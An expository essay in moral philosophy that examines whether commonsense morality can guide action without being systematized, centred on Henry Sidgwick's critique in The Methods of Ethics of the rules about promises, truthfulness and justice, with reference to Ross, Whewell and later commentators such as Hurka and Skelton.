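# Is commonsense morality coherent enough to guide action without being turned into a system?

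## What is commonsense morality, and what would make it incoherent?

Commonsense morality is the body of moral rules and judgments that most people in a society accept without deriving them from a theory. Its rules include keeping promises, telling the truth, being fair, not harming others, and helping people in trouble. Two of these rules conflict in an example from *The Right and the Good* (1930), by the Oxford philosopher W. D. Ross. Someone has promised to meet a friend at a set time for some trivial purpose, and on the way comes across a serious accident whose victims need help. Ross gave the answer that nearly everyone gives, which is to stop and help, and let the friend wait.

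People can reach that answer without a theory, but explaining it is harder. One explanation is that stopping does more good than turning up on time. Ross preferred to say that we have a duty to keep promises and a duty to relieve distress, and that the second is weightier in these circumstances. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether people can rely on rules that leave such a question open or must first turn them into a system.

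The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Theory* (2022) uses "common-sense morality" to mean the judgments, intuitions and principles people hold before any theorizing. On its account, these include permissions as well as demands. People may pursue projects that matter to them even when they could do more good elsewhere. They may also give up their own good for another person's sake, even when they lose more than the other person gains, but they may not impose the same sacrifice on somebody else.

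Philosophers develop moral theories to try to explain judgments like these, correct them, or both. Consequentialism is the view that the right act is the one with the best outcome. In utilitarianism, its best-known form, the best outcome is the one with the most total (or average) happiness. Deontology is the view that morality requires or forbids some acts for reasons other than the value of their outcomes, for instance because one gave one's word. Consequentialists and deontologists can agree about the accident, so Ross used a different case to show where they disagree. Suppose that keeping a promise and helping someone to whom one has promised nothing would do exactly the same amount of good. Ross had no hesitation in saying that one should keep the promise, whereas anyone who counts only the good produced has to judge the two acts equally right.

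Commonsense morality is not any of these theories. Its rule about promises looks deontological, while its rule about helping is one consequentialists endorse. Most people who hold both rules have never asked which is more basic.

### Sidgwick's project, and Whewell's place in it

Much of the modern debate about whether these rules are coherent goes back to the Cambridge philosopher Henry Sidgwick (1838–1900). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Henry Sidgwick* (2004) recounts that he resigned his fellowship at Trinity College in 1869 because it required him to subscribe to the Thirty-Nine Articles of the Church of England, which he could no longer do in good conscience. He later wrote that he had worked out much of his ethics while struggling with that decision, and he published the result as *The Methods of Ethics* (1874; seventh edition 1907).

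Sidgwick wanted to examine "methods", the procedures people use to work out what they ought to do, rather than to preach a morality. He thought ordinary people used several of these methods without noticing the difference. Egoists aim at their own greatest happiness and utilitarians at everyone's. Intuitionists hold that certain kinds of act are right in themselves, and that people can see this without tracing an act's further consequences.

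Sidgwick's "dogmatic intuitionism" is a developed form of this last method. According to Sidgwick, its adherents believe that ordinary moral reasoning already contains general rules that a careful mind can recognize as certainly valid. Ordinary people grasp these rules well enough for most practical purposes but can state them only roughly. The moralist's job is to state them exactly and define their terms so that the rules are precise and don't conflict. "Dogmatic" refers to a stage of reflection between trusting conscience to judge each act as it comes and the more philosophical search for a deeper principle underneath the rules.

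Sidgwick had met an example of the dogmatic kind as a student. William Whewell was Master of Trinity and professor of moral philosophy, and his textbook was set reading there. Whewell, in *The Elements of Morality, Including Polity* (1845), took geometry as his model. He wanted moral propositions that follow from axioms by rigorous steps, and he thought that people could build such a system before settling what makes the axioms true, much as Euclid's geometry came before the philosophy of geometry. He offered five main principles:

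- humanity: man is to be loved as man;
- justice: each man is to have his own;
- truth: we must conform to the general understanding that the use of language implies;
- purity: the higher parts of our nature must govern the lower;
- order: we must obey the laws of the land, as necessary conditions of morality.

He then added a principle of earnestness, which requires the affections to be energetic as well as rightly directed, and a principle of moral purpose, which holds that wealth, power and the like are worth seeking only as means to moral ends.

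The book left Sidgwick with the lasting impression that intuitionist moralists were "hopelessly loose" in their definitions and axioms compared with mathematicians. For example, "Each man is to have his own" sounds like an axiom, but it does not settle what belongs to whom, which is what people quarrel about.

Sidgwick learned utilitarianism from John Stuart Mill and found it a relief from rules that had struck him as confused and arbitrary. He later came to think that utilitarianism itself needed an intuition at its base, since nothing else could show that anyone ought to aim at the general happiness. Having admitted one intuition, he had to ask why he should not admit all those the orthodox moralists offered. He could not just consult the plain man's conscience, because he suspected that "plain men agreed rather verbally than really". Then he reread Aristotle and found in him the common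 morality of Greece, made consistent by careful comparison. Sidgwick resolved to do the same for the morality of his own society, and he wrote the resulting survey, the first eleven chapters of Book III, before the rest of the *Methods*.

Scholars dispute how far that survey answers Whewell. The biographical entry *Sidgwick, Henry (1838–1900)* treats Book III as an implicit attack on Whewell's framework. Sergio Cremaschi (2008), in *Nothing to invite or to reward a separate examination*, argues that Sidgwick dismissed Whewell's doctrine as an idle tidying of received opinion without criticizing it in detail, and used Whewell to illustrate the limits of common sense. If Cremaschi is right, the survey counts against commonsense rules as Sidgwick formulated them, but a better formulation might escape its objections. Whewell's doctrine is still the clearest example of what Sidgwick was testing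 for, a morality of ordinary rules that works like geometry.

### Five complaints

Calling commonsense morality "incoherent" is imprecise, because the word can refer to at least five different complaints, and a person can accept some of them while rejecting the rest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports wide agreement among ethicists that common sense is "a bit of a mess", but that description doesn't specify which complaint is meant.

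One complaint is that the rules contradict one another. Two rules do this when together they require and forbid the same act. For example, "never break a promise" and "always help the victims of an accident" conflict when someone who has promised to meet a friend comes across an accident on the way. Sidgwick took any such conflict as proof that at least one of the rules needs qualifying. But the complaint depends on the rules having no exceptions, and few people think a promise must never be broken. A subtler version compares verdicts on different cases. Most people think it wrong for a surgeon to kill one healthy person and use the organs to save five patients, yet they think the driver of a runaway trolley may turn it onto a side track where it will kill one person instead of five. These verdicts contradict each other only if there is no morally relevant difference between the cases, and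 philosophers disagree about whether there is one.

A single rule can also cause trouble on its own through boundary vagueness, when it is unclear which acts the rule covers. Anthony Skelton, in *Review of David Phillips, Sidgwick's The Methods of Ethics*, says Sidgwick worried, for example, about whether a promise still binds once the person who received it has died. The question arises even if no other duty conflicts with the promise, because it is about what "keep your promises" means.

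Sometimes, however, two rules plainly apply and nothing settles which wins. This is weight indeterminacy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example that is less clear than the road accident, where everyone knows the answer. Malory has promised to take Chris grocery shopping, but Sam calls to beg for help with burst pipes, and Malory goes to Sam. That may be right, but no commonsense rule determines how bad a leak must be to outweigh a promise of a given firmness. If the leak were slower or Chris were hungrier, sensible people would start to disagree, and more exact definitions of "promise" and "emergency" would not help them.

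The fourth complaint applies even if all of this can be put right. Sidgwick suggested that if moralists had defined the rules so well that they fitted together perfectly, covered all human conduct and left no practical question unanswered, the code might still look like an "accidental aggregate of precepts". A person can be quite sure that returning favours, telling the truth and not hurting people are all duties and still want to know what makes them all duties. Ross did not think the lack of a common explanation was a fault. He saw no reason to expect every duty to be a duty for the same reason, and he thought it worse to force the facts into a neat scheme than to leave them unsystematic.

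The remaining complaint is that the people who apply the rules change their judgments without reason. Someone forgives a missed lunch on Monday, for example, and condemns an identical one on Thursday. Sidgwick observed that the same person judges the same conduct differently at different times, although their knowledge of the circumstances has hardly changed. He also noted that people who seem equally competent to judge often disagree. Strictly speaking, neither observation counts against the rules, just as pupils' mistakes in arithmetic don't count against addition. However, we can check a sum without relying on the pupils' answers, and if we can find out what commonsense morality requires only by asking people what they think, then unstable answers leave it uncertain what the rules are.

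### Two standards, and the degrees of a system

How much these complaints matter depends on what the rules are for. They might have to guide ordinary conduct, so that people who hold them usually know what to do in the situations they usually face. Or they might have to serve as axioms of a science of ethics, the first premises from which a moralist could deduce the rest of our duties. Sidgwick required a proposition to meet four conditions to serve as such an axiom, including precision and consistency with the other axioms.

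Sidgwick judged commonsense morality differently by each standard. After surveying its rules, he concluded that none of them even appears to be a scientific axiom. At the end of the same chapter, he warned readers not to take this too far. The main part of what each rule requires is clear enough, he wrote, and a rule does not lose its force because its margins are obscure. He thought commonsense morality might well be "perfectly adequate to give practical guidance to common people in common circumstances".

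This is consistent. A vague premise spoils a proof because the reader cannot tell whether the next deduction falls within the premise's clear cases or its borderline ones. Someone standing beside a wrecked car only needs that one case to be clear. Whewell remarked that the language of the practical land-measurer is often the best for expressing a geometrical demonstration. He meant to praise plain speech, but the comparison also counts against him, since a surveyor can use a chain to find where a field ends even though the chain is not exact enough to prove a theorem.

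So a rule that fails as an axiom may still work as a guide, depending on which of the five complaints applies. The lack of a common explanation would ruin a science of ethics but make no difference to someone deciding what to do at the roadside. Unsettled clashes between duties leave people without guidance whenever they occur, and how much harm that does depends on how often people run into them, which Sidgwick did not measure. The agreement he relied on was rough, and he claimed it only for "educated persons of the same age and country". Skelton reads him as rejecting dogmatic intuitionism because it is too vague for comprehensive practical guidance. It could still be good enough for common circumstances, but this reading implies that its rules leave some cases unsettled.

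People who already have a system face the same gap between theory and practice. Philosophers distinguish a criterion of rightness, which is what makes acts right, from a decision procedure, which is what people should think about when they choose. A utilitarian can hold that happiness is the criterion and still advise people to decide by the ordinary rules. Sidgwick gave roughly this advice, saying that people should follow common sense in general and depart from it only where the argument against it is decisive. So even if utilitarianism is true, it does not follow that people should stop acting on commonsense rules.

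The answer also depends on the degree of systematization, which means deriving, ranking or sharpening moral rules by a small set of explicit principles. The mildest form is to sharpen one rule, for example by adding that a promise lapses when the person who received it releases the promiser. A moralist can go further and rank the rules, or write exceptions into them, so that particular pairs no longer conflict. Doing this for all conduct would produce the complete code that dogmatic intuitionists hoped for. A still more ambitious form is to derive the ordinary rules from a few deeper principles or from a single one. Whewell used seven such principles. Skelton explains that Sidgwick relied on the principle of utility alone to remedy the vagueness of the ordinary rules, account for their exceptions and bind them together.

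Deriving a rule from a principle carries a risk that sharpening the rule does not. If the principle is the reason for the rule, the rule has to give way when they conflict. Sidgwick accepted this openly, holding that philosophers should tell people what they ought to think, which will not always be what they do think. Whether that is a gain depends on which judgments deserve more trust. Thomas Hurka writes in *Common Themes from Sidgwick to Ewing* that Sidgwick and his student G. E. Moore put most faith in judgments about abstract principles, while E. F. Carritt and A. C. Ewing, later members of the same British school, put most faith in judgments about particular cases. For someone who sides with Carritt, a principle that condemned stopping at the accident would be a bad principle. Such a person could welcome a sharper rule about promises and still reject derivation.

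Sidgwick granted that ordinary moral opinion is loose, shifting and in places contradictory, but he did not think this proved that it could yield no exact principles. To test its rules fairly, he took them one at a time, set aside opinions peculiar to him as far as he was aware of them, and tried to state each rule as precisely as common sense would allow.

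## What happens when the rules on promises, truth and justice are made precise?

Once he had surveyed the rules of common sense, Sidgwick (1907), in *The Methods of Ethics*, asked whether any of them was self-evident, meaning that a person could see it to be true just by understanding it. Plenty of false beliefs feel self-evident, so he set four conditions for a trustworthy first principle:

- clarity: its terms must be clear and precise;
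- reflection: it must still seem self-evident after careful thought;
- consistency: it must not conflict with anything else we accept as self-evident;
- agreement: nobody who is as competent to judge as we are may deny it.

A proposition that fully met every condition would be as certain as anything can be. He asked only that the premises of a serious inquiry come close to meeting them all.

The demand for reflection guards against two errors. People mistake strong feelings for insights, because they tend to call whatever they desire desirable. They also mistake ideas they have often heard for insights. Sidgwick used etiquette as a comparison. A well-bred person sees at a glance what is polite, as clearly as he sees what is right, yet the rules of politeness have no authority except the custom of polite society. We easily notice such conventions in other people's morality, and Sidgwick thought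 we should suspect some in our own.

The demand for agreement rests on the idea that truth is the same for all minds. If two people contradict each other, at least one is wrong, and Sidgwick held that neither can remain certain without grounds for thinking the other is mistaken. Skelton (2010), in *Henry Sidgwick's Moral Epistemology*, points out that competent dissent removes certainty but agreement adds no support. Skelton also doubts how seriously Sidgwick meant the demand, since Sidgwick scarcely considered the people who rejected his own axioms. This doesn't rescue the commonsense rules, but it suggests that he judged them more strictly than the principles he put in their place.

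Hurka (2014), in *Sidgwick on Consequentialism and Deontology*, argues that careful reflection shows only that a proposition really does *seem* self-evident. If it showed that the proposition *was* self-evident, the other conditions on the list would seem unnecessary. But a moral rule can seem true to a careful person and still be false, just as a straight line can look bent. The conditions of consistency and agreement are meant to catch such errors.

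### Vague or disputed

Sidgwick thought the ordinary rules could not meet all four conditions at once. While they remain "somewhat vague generalities", nearly everyone accepts them, and a person who denied that we ought to keep promises would seem eccentric. But rules this vague fail the condition of clarity. When the moralist defines a rule's terms and adds its exceptions, people who had accepted the rule disagree about the precise version.

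Skelton and Hurka read this argument slightly differently. Skelton takes a rule to fail on either clarity or agreement. Hurka applies all four conditions. On his reading, the loose rule passes on reflection and agreement but fails on clarity and consistency, and the exact rule does the reverse. Hurka's reading is closer to the text, because Sidgwick complained about the complexity of the exact rules as well as the disputes over them. It also makes the argument harder to answer, because even if everybody accepted a rule with ten exceptions, they would still have to see, just by understanding the rule, that those exceptions were the right ones.

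The argument does not apply to a rule that is empty. Nobody denies that we ought to act reasonably. But if this means only that we ought to do what we see to be reasonable, it amounts, as Sidgwick remarked, to saying that it is our duty to do what we judge to be our duty. That fails his requirement that first principles be "significant" as well as certain. If the rule means that we should get into the habit of reasoning before we act, it is informative but no longer obvious, since many people think it better to marry because one has fallen in love than to carry out a calm and deliberate plan.

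Sidgwick's evidence was his reflection on how people talk and judge. He asked readers whether they could state a clear, self-evident principle for each kind of conduct, and whether the people whose moral judgment they trusted actually used it. Critics complained that he never explained how to identify these people. Sidgwick replied in a footnote that he had hardly needed to, because his results were largely negative, and that his argument would only be stronger if common sense was more doubtful than he had said. He said he had taken care not to exaggerate the doubts. Still, a reader who finds more agreement than he did has some reason to resist his conclusion, and he did no survey of opinions that could settle the matter.

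### "Keep your promises"

Sidgwick expected that if common sense contained any axiom, it would be the rule about promises, which seemed to him simpler, more certain and more definite than the other rules he had examined.

Sidgwick began by asking what a promise adds to a plain statement. If I say I intend to give up alcohol for a year and then drink after a week, people may laugh at me for being inconsistent, but if I had pledged to abstain, they would call me untrustworthy. He concluded that the duty is to satisfy expectations we have intentionally raised in somebody else, rather than to make our actions match our words.

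The first qualification concerns how the other person understood the promise. The promiser has to do what both parties took him to be undertaking, whether they stated it or left it tacit. If they understood it differently, strictly speaking there was no promise. Yet most people would still hold the promiser to an expectation that anyone would naturally have formed. Sidgwick treated this as a duty of justice rather than of good faith. He explained that we decide what was natural by imagining what an average person would have expected, given the customary use of words. We also think, he said, that a party who departs from custom without notice should bear the loss. This test gives no answer where custom is ambiguous or changing.

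Oaths of office are harder still. The person taking the oath can't alter the words, members of the public may understand them more or less strictly, and their meaning may have changed since they were drafted. Because people want the office, even fairly conscientious ones take the oath in a strained sense, and if enough do so, that sense becomes the accepted one. Sidgwick thought it right to follow the new understanding once the change was complete. But as long as some of the public still take the words literally, conscientious people disagree about what the oath requires.

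Release causes less trouble. The promisee, the person to whom a promise is made, can cancel it. Hardly anyone would object to the resulting rule, which is to do what you and the promisee both understood you to be undertaking, unless the promisee releases you.

But a dead promisee can't release anybody. Suppose a man promised his dying brother to keep the family shop open, and all the customers have since moved away. People often say that he should carry out his brother's intention. Sidgwick noticed that this could mean either what the brother understood by the words, which was that the shop should stay open, or what he hoped to achieve by it, such as an income for his widow. Ordinarily a promiser must do what he promised, even if he thinks it a poor way of getting what the promisee wants. But when circumstances have changed and nobody can revise the promise, most people would look to the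 further aim. The man then has to guess what his brother would have wanted in a situation his brother never imagined. Some people would rather stick to the letter of the promise, while others say that it no longer binds at all.

Most people agree that a promise obtained by force or fraud does not bind, but Sidgwick showed that this agreement weakens as the fraud becomes less blatant. If both parties understood that the promise depended on some statement being true, and the statement is false, the promise does not bind. If the promise was unconditional but the promiser would clearly never have made it without the lie, most people would probably still let him off. It is less clear whether he is bound if the lie was only one of several reasons he had for promising, or if the other party merely suggested something false or kept quiet about an important fact. English law often allowed a seller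 to keep quiet about defects in his goods, but that doesn't settle whether the buyer is morally obliged to go through with the purchase. If both parties made the same innocent mistake, most people would probably say that the promise stands. Cases of force form a similar series, from threats of violence to mild intimidation.

The next qualification concerns the promiser's earlier obligations. A promise to do something immoral does not bind, since otherwise people could escape any duty by promising not to perform it. But in Sidgwick's example, a man who has promised all the money he can spare to an undeserving friend has a duty not to give it to a deserving hospital, although without the promise he might have had a duty to prefer the hospital. So a promise can override some earlier duties and not others. To decide whether it can override a duty to give one's children a good education, we would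 need to know which duties are strict, and Sidgwick had already found that people couldn't say where strict duty ends.

Keeping a promise may harm the person it was made to, and we generally think that no promise can make it right to harm someone. Suppose that I have promised to do something for a friend but now think it will hurt him. He disagrees, and insists. Sidgwick thought that nobody would tell me to keep my promise in an extreme case, such as when I have promised to give him something that I now know to be poison. It is less clear whether I may also refuse him a promised loan that I expect him to waste. At some point I should defer to his view of his own interests, but common sense does not determine where that point is.

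Harm to the promiser raises the same problem. People usually hold someone to a foolish promise even if keeping it will harm him more than it benefits the promisee. But Sidgwick thought many conscientious people would say he ought to break it if the harm to him were enormous and the benefit slight.

The last and broadest qualification covers promises that were free, fair and sensible when made, but whose circumstances have changed so much that keeping them would have quite different effects from those the parties foresaw. Everybody would probably agree that the promisee ought to release the promiser. If he refuses, some people say that the promise still binds. Others say that a large enough change cancels it, perhaps because everyone makes promises on the understanding that circumstances will stay much the same. Sidgwick objected that this second view makes the duty much less definite, since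 it leaves unclear how much change is enough.

Putting all this together, Sidgwick found a clear consensus only for a rule with a long list of conditions. A promise binds if:

- the promiser clearly believes that he knows how the promisee understood it;
- the promisee is still able to release him, and will not;
- the promisee did not obtain it by force or fraud;
- it does not conflict with definite prior obligations;
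- the parties do not believe that keeping it will harm the promisee;
- keeping it will not demand a disproportionate sacrifice from the promiser;
- circumstances have not materially changed.

He overstated his own findings when he wrote that if any of these conditions fails, "the consensus seems to become evanescent". One of them fails when the promisee grants a release or when the promised act is a crime, yet everyone agrees that the promise does not bind in either case.

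Reviewing the results, Sidgwick thought everyone could accept three of the qualifications: both parties must understand the promise in the same sense, the promisee can cancel it, and it cannot override determinate prior obligations. Most people have never thought of these qualifications, but he didn't count that against them. Most people also can't define a circle as a figure bounded by a line whose points are all equally far from the centre, but when they hear the definition, they recognize the perfect form of the roundness they already had in mind. So Sidgwick thought a rule could sometimes be made precise without losing people's assent.

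The remaining qualifications require people to make a decision, and people decide differently. When someone proposes that promises lapse if circumstances change materially, people don't recognize what they had always meant, as they would with the definition of a circle. Sidgwick conceded that a vote might produce a decided majority for some qualifications and against others. A majority does not meet his condition of agreement, although it might help someone who wants to know what others will expect of him.

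These rules are hard to make exact mostly because they use words of degree. A sacrifice can be more or less disproportionate, and a change more or less material, so an exact rule would need a threshold. Suppose the rule were that a promise lapses when keeping it would burden the promiser ten times as much as it would benefit the promisee. That rule would be clear and would give the accepted answer in extreme cases, but nobody could see that ten was right and nine was wrong. This vagueness about where to draw the line would remain even if people were perfectly consistent and agreed about every clear case.

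Sidgwick also thought that the discussion should shake people's confidence in the simple rule that promises ought to be kept. In his view, anyone who states the rule without reservation has not thought about these cases and will hesitate once he does. He seems right about stating the rule without reservation, but it is less clear that anyone ought to hesitate over an ordinary promise to return a book on Friday, which meets every condition on the list.

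### Telling the truth

The duty to tell the truth looks easier to state, and many moralists had offered it as a model axiom. Sidgwick thought that it concerns the beliefs we cause, so we have to choose words that we believe will give the person we are addressing a true belief, not just words that could be true in some accepted sense.

A polite formula deceives nobody if everyone knows what it means, as when a man "has great pleasure in accepting" a tiresome invitation and is understood to mean only that he will come. But when a servant tells an inconvenient caller from the country that the master is "not at home", the caller may not know the convention, and Sidgwick found that people were unsure about this case. Legally required declarations of religious belief raised the same difficulty. People disputed whether a man could sign in any sense the words commonly have, or only in the sense the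 legislature had intended. Sidgwick himself had this difficulty with the Thirty-Nine Articles.

Once the duty concerns beliefs, it is unclear whether it also covers the conclusions that a speaker can foresee his listener drawing. A perfectly candid person would make sure that these were true, but Sidgwick found respectable people relaxing the duty in opposite directions. Some held that a speaker may use fictions to lead people to an important truth that they could not otherwise grasp. His example was religious people who solemnly affirmed that God made the world in six days and rested on the seventh, though they thought this false, in order to convey that one to six is the proper ratio of rest to labour.

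A more common view was that what we say must be true, but that we may use true statements to mislead. On this view, someone guarding a secret may not lie, but he may turn a question aside without raising suspicion, or say something accurate that misleads the questioner. Others replied that if we are going to deceive someone at all, it is mere formalism to care how we do it. Each of these positions is reasonably precise, but each has serious opponents, so a moralist who writes any of them into the rule loses the general agreement that "tell the truth" had.

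People also disagreed about the basis of the duty to tell the truth. Kant held that a liar destroys his own dignity, so we owe truthfulness to ourselves. Others think we owe it to our hearers, who have a right to the truth but can forfeit it. These accounts lead to different exceptions. If a robber asks where I keep my money, he may have forfeited his right to a true answer, but it is hard to see how his conduct could affect what I owe to my own dignity. Sidgwick added that if we may kill to defend ourselves, it would be strange if we were not allowed to lie, and he found that common sense did not clearly forbid such lies.

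Sidgwick reported that people also openly accepted some lies. Most thought a barrister over-scrupulous if he refused to say something he knew to be false when his client's instructions required it. In a footnote, Sidgwick rejected the defence that the barrister only passes on what his client says, because a barrister persuades by working the client's false statements into an account he appears to believe himself. Most people would also lie without hesitation to an invalid if the truth might give him a dangerous shock, and would tell children fictions about matters they thought unsuitable for them. Readers today may well disagree about the invalid. If so, the exception reflected the opinion of its time, which is the sort of thing that the reflection Sidgwick demanded is supposed to detect.

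Sidgwick argued that once we admit that any of these benevolent lies is right, we need to know which ones are. He could see no way to tell except to weigh the good a lie does against the damage it does to trust. He thought common sense also appealed to consequences under many of its other rules.

Defenders of an exceptionless rule against lying argued that a rule permitting lies in certain circumstances would defeat itself. If everyone knew the rule, nobody in those circumstances would believe the lies, and they would be useless. One of Sidgwick's three replies was that a loss of trust is sometimes just what we want. If people who ask impertinent questions expect to hear lies, they will stop asking, and secrets will be safer. Another was that lies can go on working after everyone knows they are allowed. Jurors know that a barrister has a duty to put his client's case as plausibly as possible,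 and a skilful one still convinces them that he believes it.

In his remaining reply, Sidgwick rejected the objector's assumption that it is never right to act on a maxim if it would be bad for everybody to act on it. He accepted that whatever is right for me is right for anyone in similar conditions. But those conditions may include my knowledge that most people don't act as I do, and my well-founded belief that my example will not lead them to. The permission then covers only people in those conditions, and nobody would be in them if many people acted the same way. Sidgwick granted that the danger to trust is still a strong reason to tell the truth, but he denied that it proves the rule has no exceptions.

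Sidgwick's argument is stronger for truth-telling than for promises, because questions about what a listener will infer can arise in any conversation, while the disputed questions about promises mostly arise when something has gone wrong, such as a death or a fraud. Even so, he thought that, apart from conventional phrases, people do not usually find the rule hard to apply, because they commonly know quite well whether they are deceiving someone.

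### Being fair

Sidgwick had the most trouble with justice. He wanted a definition that competent judges would accept as a clear statement of what they had always meant. The definition could "clip the ragged edge of common usage" but not cut away any considerable part of it.

He found that people agree on a core principle of impartiality. A just person gives equal attention to every claim he recognizes, and a just judge applies the law in the same way to everyone it covers. But impartiality isn't enough for justice, because officials can apply an unjust law impartially. A law that conscripted only men with red hair would be unjust even if the army took every red-haired man without favour, because hair colour is no reason for treating people differently. We therefore also need to know which reasons are good ones, and we can't work that out from the principle of impartiality.

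One answer is that justice requires us to satisfy the expectations that people have naturally formed. Sidgwick first tested this on private conduct. If a poor man stops buying from a tradesman because the tradesman has become a Quaker, we may think this unreasonable, but we would hardly call it unjust. If a rich country gentleman did the same to a poor neighbour, many people would call it persecution. The cases differ only in how much disappointment they cause. Sidgwick found "a sort of margin or dim borderland" around the definite claims of justice. It contains expectations that are not quite claims, and we cannot say whether justice requires us to satisfy them.

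Legislation raises the same problem on a larger scale. People choose trades and invest their savings assuming that the law will stay roughly as it is, and they feel entitled to compensation when it changes. Sidgwick compared their expectations to ripples in a pond, which spread more widely as they grow fainter. No government could compensate for every disappointed expectation, and he knew of no self-evident principle for separating an injustice from a mere hardship.

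Justice can't consist only of satisfying expectations. Old laws create the firmest expectations, so no old law could then be unjust. Yet people became convinced that laws establishing slavery were unjust, and they can hardly have got that conviction from the settled order of a slave-owning society. Sidgwick thought that the word "natural" concealed the difficulty. A natural expectation may be one that people usually have, or one that they would have in a society arranged as it ought to be. He called the corresponding parts of the notion of justice Conservative Justice and Ideal Justice. Under Conservative Justice, a reformer should respect arrangements on which people have built their lives, even when Ideal Justice requires him to change them.

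Sidgwick also found no agreement about the ideal. One version makes freedom the ultimate aim, so that we owe other people nothing except to leave them alone and keep our contracts with them. But this principle leaves open how much freedom a person may sign away. Sidgwick argued that if freedom includes the right to bind oneself to future work, it must also include the right to do so permanently and unconditionally, which amounts to selling oneself into slavery. To avoid this, the principle's supporters have to add limits that the idea of freedom doesn't supply.

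The other version holds that people should get what they deserve, but this leaves open whether they deserve a reward for their effort or for its results. Sidgwick observed that results depend on luck, inborn talent and education provided by others, and it seems unfair to reward people for these advantages. Good character also comes partly from inheritance and upbringing, so perhaps we should reward only the effort people freely make. A determinist will say that even this effort has causes outside the person. In that case nobody deserves more than anyone else, and perfect justice would give everyone equal happiness. Sidgwick then asked why this should apply only to human beings and not to every creature that can feel. He thought the argument had by then eliminated the ordinary notion of desert and gone beyond common sense.

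He thought metaphysics makes little practical difference here, because nobody can separate the part of an achievement due to free choice from the part due to nature and circumstances. People have to settle for rewarding one another for the worth of the services they intend to give. They must still find a way to measure that worth. People usually use "fair price" to mean the customary price, but in a modern economy prices change with competition, and no informed person calls every change unjust.

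Sidgwick gave several reasons to doubt that the fair price is whatever a free market sets. A geologist who discovers signs of a valuable mine under a stranger's land may buy the land at its market price without telling the owner. Reasonable people would not blame the geologist, but the owner gets less than the land is worth. If only one person is near enough to save a drowning rich man, it would be unfair for that person to demand half the man's wealth, although the man would gladly agree to pay it. A keen worker bargains less well than a reluctant one and so earns less, though keenness seems a poor reason to pay someone less. A scientific discovery may be of great value to society but have no market price.

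Some socialists proposed that expert judges set the rewards instead, and Sidgwick thought this would come closer to perfect justice if it could work. But he did not see how the judges could compare the labour of designing something with the labour of making it, or the scientist who discovers a principle with the inventor who applies it. He concluded that we should stop trying to build a society that rewards every service with exactly what it is worth, and he doubted whether people guided by common sense had ever seriously hoped for one.

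Sidgwick's argument about desert is more open to challenge than his argument about promises. In *Sidgwick and Rawls on Distributive Justice and Desert*, Miller finds Sidgwick's reasons for rejecting desert unclear and in places dependent on disputable conceptual or metaphysical claims. For example, someone who thinks people can deserve credit for talents they did not choose will reject the first step in the move from results to effort as the basis of desert. By contrast, we can see that a promise to the dead is puzzling without any comparable theory.

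The same difficulties arise with punishment. According to Sidgwick, most people think that the penalty should match the seriousness of the crime, but they have no clear way of measuring it. A patriot who leads a hopeless rebellion means well and does great harm. Most people think better of him than of a man who rebels for gain, but they would not reduce his sentence in proportion.

Hurka helps to distinguish two problems in these cases. Some involve a rule with unclear edges, such as the promise to a dead man. In others, a single rule contains considerations that conflict. Gratitude is a simple example, because we might measure what we owe a benefactor by the size of the benefit or by the trouble he took. Justice contains many more such considerations, and Sidgwick spoke of "a whole swarm of principles" that can conflict. Keeping only one of them would make the rule precise, but it would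 discard far more of what people mean by fairness than the unclear cases. If we instead keep several and weigh them, weight indeterminacy appears inside the rule itself.

### What exactly had failed

Many of Sidgwick's contemporaries thought these chapters had settled the subject. Hurka quotes Hastings Rashdall, who said the task had been done "once for all", and F. H. Hayward, who thought most of Book III was beyond dispute. But Hurka finds the critique unpersuasive and unfair, mainly because Sidgwick did not properly account for duties that bind us but can be outweighed.

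Hurka also notes that Sidgwick only briefly mentioned the rule against harming others, and so hardly discussed whether killing someone is worse than failing to save him, a question many philosophers now regard as the heart of deontology. Sidgwick did say in his review that the duty not to cause people pain against their will is broadly unquestionable, and that we have no clear and generally accepted principle for deciding when we may cause pain for a greater good. But he spent only a few lines on this, compared with a whole chapter on justice. His results for promises and truth are therefore less informative than they might be about the rule against harm, which may be the rule people hold most firmly.

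Sidgwick's conclusion was narrower than Rashdall's praise suggests. He claimed that even careful analysis cannot get scientific axioms out of common sense. That defeats dogmatic intuitionism, but he denied having shown that people lack distinct moral impulses, or that words like "justice" and "good faith" are empty. He allowed that the ordinary rules might be an adequate guide in "common circumstances". He thought that trying to make a system of them only draws attention to their imperfections "without helping us to remove them".

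For promises, "common circumstances" might mean those in which every condition on Sidgwick's list holds: both parties are alive, neither has cheated the other, and nothing much has changed. Most promises probably meet these conditions. The concession fits justice less well. When Sidgwick summed up his chapter on justice, he said that impartiality leaves the definition "required for practical guidance" obviously incomplete, and people who set wages or reform old laws do so in quite ordinary circumstances. He observed that they mostly keep to contracts and definite expectations and leave the general fairness of the outcome to take care of itself.

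## Do commonsense rules rest on their consequences?

When Sidgwick tried to make the ordinary rules exact, he noticed that people generally settled unclear cases by asking what good or harm would follow. He never denied that people judge some acts right or wrong without thinking about happiness. But he came to believe that their rules, and even the exceptions they allowed, mostly promoted happiness, so that people who lived by them were utilitarians without knowing it. If he was right, commonsense morality already has an underlying system, and the moralist only has to make it explicit.

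### Sidgwick's case

Sidgwick began with exceptions to the rule that promises must be kept. If people had to keep promises obtained by fraud or force, they would gain more by fraud and force and use them more often, though he acknowledged that a robber who can't rely on his victim's promise may do something worse to him. When circumstances have changed greatly, breaking a promise still disappoints someone, but the hopes it disappoints are no longer the ones the promise created. People also blame a man much more for breaking a promise somebody has relied on than for breaking a pledge of abstinence that concerned nobody else. All this is what we would expect if breaking promises is wrong because of the harm it does.

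He found the same pattern in truth-telling. People hesitate to say either that we must answer a criminal truthfully when the answer would help him commit his crime, or that we may lie to him. Sidgwick thought a utilitarian should share this hesitation, because even one lie in a good cause can weaken a valuable habit. So utilitarianism matched people's doubts as well as their verdicts, including some verdicts that otherwise look odd. Sidgwick suggested, for example, that people excuse the geologist who keeps quiet about the mine because they are half aware of how much wealth a society would lose if people could not profit from knowledge they had worked to acquire.

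Sidgwick also drew evidence from conflicts between duties. Conservatives and reformers, for example, disagree about whether to upset expectations that people have formed under existing law in order to distribute wealth more fairly. The idea of justice supports both sides. A utilitarian can compare the advantages of each course, and Sidgwick thought people did this in practice. He thought they also did it when deciding on punishments. After a civil war they wanted even patriotic rebels executed, and after a railway accident they wanted severe penalties for carelessness they would normally have thought trivial. Their views about what offenders deserved would have led to milder sentences in both cases. Sidgwick added that even people who called a rule self-evident defended their own interpretation of it as useful.

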